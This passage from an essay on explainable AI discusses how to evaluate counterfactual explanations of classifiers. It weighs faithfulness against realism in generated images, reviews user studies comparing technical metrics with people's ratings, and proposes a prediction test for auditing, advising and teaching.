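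*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists plausibility as a desirable property because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) goes further and proposes judging explanations partly by whether they are plausible in context, because the users it consulted never asked how the algorithm worked. One of its experts objected that in medicine "it may be more fatal if one has a false explanation". Users who don't ask how the algorithm works may still assume that the explanation gives the classifier's real reason, just as some of Singla and colleagues' radiology residents assumed that the network reasoned as they did.

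By July 2026 the debate had turned to language models that explain their own answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes these explanations as highly plausible but questionably faithful. It keeps plausibility as a criterion but asks evaluators to measure it more carefully. They should record who is judging, since the judgement depends on expertise. For example, an engineer who has seen classifiers rely on scanner marks might find explanation A believable. The paper also asks evaluators to allow for several valid explanations instead of comparing everything with one human answer.

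### Does a revealing image have to be realistic?

The dispute over generated images is more about whether they are consistent with the real data than whether people believe them, although realistic images are usually also easier to believe. Altmeyer and colleagues prioritize faithfulness to the classifier. They think an odd-looking explanation shows a problem with the classifier, which should be fixed by training a better one instead of masked with a generator.

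Bender and colleagues (2025) distinguish explaining a classifier from editing a picture, where the only purpose is a high-quality image. They have in mind "Clever Hans" classifiers, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. An explanation has to reveal the cue such a classifier actually uses, and they repeat an older principle from work on expert systems that a misleading explanation is worse than none. They still want the change in the image to be clear. If a face is on the border between smiling and serious, they prefer one decisive change to the mouth over faint changes to unrelated pixels, even if those add up to a smaller change. Explanation A meets this standard because the mark visibly disappears.

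Singla and colleagues, like Vaeth and colleagues, include realism in their definition of an explanation, and explanation A shows why it matters. A doctor can't tell from that image whether the classifier responded to the missing mark or to the new smudge. Redrawing the corner as plain background would remove that doubt, so here a more realistic image is also more informative. The same concern arises in tests that delete words or pixels to see whether the answer changes. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, note that the damaged input may fall outside the data the model learned from, so the model's response may measure faithfulness inaccurately. They replace features with other values instead.

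Kelly and colleagues argue the opposite in their 2026 paper on medical images. They say a highly realistic image may obscure the evidence the classifier used. The classifier missed a tumour in one of their brain scans, but a small edit to the scan makes the classifier answer "tumour". This shows an auditor how small a change separates the two answers, whether or not the edit looks like disease. Some of the diffusion images they used for comparison showed a completely different skin lesion from the one in the query. Such an image can make the classifier give the right answer without showing what was missing from the original.

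Their experiments support only part of this argument. On the brain scans, one version of their method succeeded 85% of the time within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, so it stays close to the query. But they did not plant a cue and check whether realistic images hid it, and they have not yet tested whether clinicians find their images useful.

Much of the conflict between faithfulness and realism disappears if the generator can draw the cue the classifier relies on. Some real X-rays have no mark, so an explanation that cleanly removes the mark would be both faithful and realistic. The conflict is unavoidable when the classifier relies on something that real images never contain, and hard to avoid when the generator's training images lacked the cue. In those cases, an evaluator has to choose whether to relax faithfulness or realism.

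A caption can also make a faithful but odd-looking image clearer without changing the image. The 2023 paper on plausibility describes a classifier that tells bees from flies partly by the flowers around them. A heat map over a flower baffles people, but they understand it when a sentence explains that the classifier used the flower, even though the flower is a bad reason for the decision. Explanation A would benefit from a caption such as "The classifier's answer changed when the mark in this corner was removed", with the table of four probabilities beside it.

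### How well technical scores match people's ratings

Researchers often use a technical score as if it measured what people want from an explanation. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) points out that, depending on the method, a counterfactual counts as plausible because it is close to the query, changes the right kind of feature, follows the data distribution or comes from the training data. The paper finds no direct evidence linking the choice of features to people's judgements, and calls for evidence on whether closeness is linked to them.

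Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, collected such evidence in a study published in March 2026. They trained classifiers on three tables of data, about poisonous mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease, and generated counterfactuals with Van Looveren and Klaise's method. 167 people then rated 85 of these for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings, which Liedeker and colleagues averaged into a combined score. They compared the ratings with seven metrics:

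- Sparsity: the number of features changed.
- Proximity: the distance from the query.
- Closeness: the average distance to the five nearest training examples.
- Diversity: how independent the changed features are of one another.
- Oracle score: the probability that the explained classifier gives the target class, multiplied by the probability from a second classifier.
- Trust score: the distance to the nearest other class divided by the distance to the predicted class.
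- Completeness: how much of the importance of the five most influential features the change covers.

| Data | Counterfactuals | Metrics that correlated with ratings | Correlation r |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three tables | 85 | Trust score | 0.307 |
| Mushrooms | 30 | Sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity, among others | −0.38 to −0.64 |
| Obesity | 30 | Diversity, trust score and completeness | 0.37 to 0.52 |
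| Heart disease | 25 | None | Not significant |

Across all the data, the other six metrics had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1 with the combined score. Even the trust score accounts for only about 9% of the variation in that score (0.307²). The trust score measures relative realism, since it is high when an example is nearer to its new class than to any other.

Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but more comprehensive ones for obesity. This conclusion depends on how they coded the answers. Their questionnaire ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so a negative correlation means a preference for small changes only if they reversed the scale before the analysis. Reversing the scale changes the sign of the correlations but not their strength.

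Combining metrics didn't reliably help predict people's ratings. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics with five kinds of predictive model. They scored each model by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average rating. Most models did worse than guessing the average. In the case they present in detail, satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best R² was 0.33 with three metrics, and adding more lowered it. Even 0.33 probably overstates how well the metrics predict satisfaction, because it is the highest of many attempts.

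For each table, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was 0.5 or larger, so it may have missed moderate ones. It also tested seven metrics against six ratings in each of three tables, and about six of those 126 correlations would look significant by chance alone. All the counterfactuals came from one generation method, and the raters were lay people recruited online. Every counterfactual had changed the classifier's answer, so the study can't show how people react to counterfactuals that don't change it.

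The metrics can still be useful despite their weak correlations with user satisfaction, because a second classifier isn't designed to predict whether people will like an explanation. But a developer can't cite good technical scores as evidence that users will be satisfied, or vice versa.

### What people prefer, and what helps them

When the explanation is advice, people's preferences depend on their circumstances. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, showed 20 crowd workers 20 invented loan refusals, each with two ways to get approval. The workers chose the option closer to the original application in 63.81% of cases, compared with 50% for random choice. The researchers had picked pairs for which plain distance favored one option and distance weighted by how hard they thought each change would be favored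 the other, so the figure might differ for ordinary pairs.

The comments explain many of the mismatches. One worker would rather move from a private employer to the government than ask for a smaller loan, a preference the researchers' weights did not reflect. Choudhury and colleagues then ran a two-day study with 41 people and built a model with separate weights for each person and limits on how much change that person would accept. It predicted people's choices with 84.37% accuracy. All the options came from the decision tree that made the loan decisions, so the study measures which true advice people prefer, not whether they can recognise a false explanation.

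*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) analysed 196 people's ratings of 30 scenarios. In one scenario, a woman with a high-school education learns that she would need a bachelor's degree to earn above the average. People rated their overall satisfaction and seven other qualities, which together explained 75.7% of the variation in satisfaction. The best predictors were feasibility, or whether the person could make the change, and trust, or the belief that the change would work. The other five qualities explained 58% without them.

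These numbers are much higher than those of Liedeker and colleagues, but they come from comparing one set of opinions with another, and someone who likes an explanation may rate it highly on everything. Trust here is also only a belief, because the raters had no way to check whether a change would really work. Domnich and colleagues had altered some of the scenarios to widen the range of quality. People can therefore be satisfied with an explanation that no classifier supports. Rating patterns also differed with medical background and experience of machine learning, so approval from the general public may not carry over to doctors.

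*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) measured what people did as well as what they said. Players in an imaginary zoo chose how many leaves from each of five plants to feed a pack of aliens. A model, unknown to the players, determined whether the pack grew or shrank. After every second round, players saw a choice that would have worked better. One group saw the closest counterfactual, and the other saw only counterfactuals that appeared in the model's training data, a strict form of data consistency.

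The group with the closest counterfactuals had significantly larger packs in the last two of the 12 rounds, although Kuhl and colleagues had expected the second group to learn more because it saw typical examples. The two groups rated the feedback as almost equally helpful, with average scores of 3.70 and 3.64, so a survey of the players would not have shown the difference in pack size.

One possible reason is that the real examples were often far from what the player had just done, because the researchers had thinned out the training data to make the two kinds of counterfactual differ. A small correction is easier to learn from than a completely different diet. The players also knew nothing about aliens, so a typical example had no particular meaning for them, whereas a doctor has seen thousands of real chests. The analysis covers only 74 of the 100 players, because the rest failed quality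 checks, and the groups did not differ significantly over the whole game. The study shows that restricting counterfactuals to real examples can make them less useful, but not that realism generally harms learning.

Doing well in the game also didn't mean that players understood the model. When asked which plants mattered, the players given the closest counterfactuals did no better than the others, and their answers were not significantly better than chance.

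### Asking people to predict the classifier

A more direct test of understanding is to have people predict the classifier's answers. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a version called forward simulation, in which people see an input and its explanation and say what the model decided. With counterfactuals this is too easy, because a picture of what would make an X-ray healthy reveals that the classifier called it diseased. The evaluator should therefore use explanations for training and test people on new cases without them:

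1. Divide participants at random into groups that see the same X-rays and the classifier's answers, with a different kind of explanation or none.
2. Show everyone new X-rays, with no answers or explanations, and ask what the classifier will say.
3. Include X-rays on which the suspected cue and the real disease point to different answers.
4. Score each prediction against the classifier's answer, even where the classifier is wrong.
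5. Ask separately how much people liked the explanations and how confident they feel.

The third step matters most. Doctors who assume that the classifier thinks as they do will predict most of its answers correctly if it is accurate. In these invented results for the scanner-mark classifier, the last column assumes that 10% of the hospital's X-rays are conflicting cases:

| Training | Mark and disease match | Mark and disease conflict | Ordinary mix |
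|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 95% | 12% | 87% |
| Explanation B | 97% | 5% | 88% |
| Explanation A | 94% | 81% | 93% |

On the ordinary mix of cases, B seems slightly better than no explanation. But the conflicting cases show that B has made people more confident in the wrong theory of what the classifier does. They score 5% on those cases, far below the 50% that guessing would give, so they are applying the wrong theory consistently.

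This test doesn't break Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against human judgement, because nobody judges the explanation and people's predictions are scored against the classifier's output. But it can't separate two cues that always occur together. A low score could mean either that the explanation is unfaithful or that people failed to see what it shows. Most of Singla and colleagues' crowd workers, for example, failed to notice the change of gender. Predictions by the same person aren't independent, so the evaluator should compare averages per person.

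Earlier studies suggest that explanations can improve either liking or prediction without improving the other. According to Domnich and colleagues, Van der Waa and colleagues found that counterfactuals increased satisfaction and trust without significantly improving prediction, while Wang and Yin found better prediction without a reliable gain in confidence or trust. Choudhury and colleagues cite two experiments by Warren and colleagues, with more than 330 people in total, in which counterfactuals improved prediction compared with causal explanations or no explanation.

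### Priorities for audits, advice and teaching

Someone auditing a model should put faithfulness first and record realism without using it to discard examples. A strict realism threshold could reject explanation A because of its smudge and keep B. Agreement is still essential, and odd examples still need the tests for adversarial changes. The auditor should also check how often the cue occurs in practice. A mark on a third of the hospital's X-rays is an urgent problem, while a pattern that no scanner produces matters mainly if someone might tamper with the images.

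**Advising an affected person.** Agreement and data consistency should both be strict requirements. If a bank tells an applicant that an extra £5,000 of income would secure a loan, the bank's classifier must approve the changed application, preferably with some margin, and the change must be possible for that applicant. Among changes that meet both requirements, the choice should depend on the applicant's preferences, because people differ so much in what they find hard to change.

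Good advice can conceal the main reason for a decision. Suppose the classifier refused a loan mostly because of the applicant's postcode, but enough extra income would outweigh it. Advice to increase income is accurate and useful, but an applicant who wants to contest the refusal needs to know about the postcode. The bank should give the advice and the reason separately and label each.

If the aim is to teach staff how a classifier behaves, faithfulness again matters most, followed by closeness to the query. The prediction test measures whether the teaching worked. Realistic examples help staff recognise the same situations at work, so the best material would show the mark disappearing from an otherwise normal X-ray.

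Teaching medical students what pneumonia looks like is a different task. The images have to be realistic and medically correct, and an expert should check them, regardless of the classifier's output. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that poorly designed explanations could spread false knowledge among users. Explanation B might be a good illustration for these students, as long as nobody tells them it shows how the classifier reached its diagnosis.
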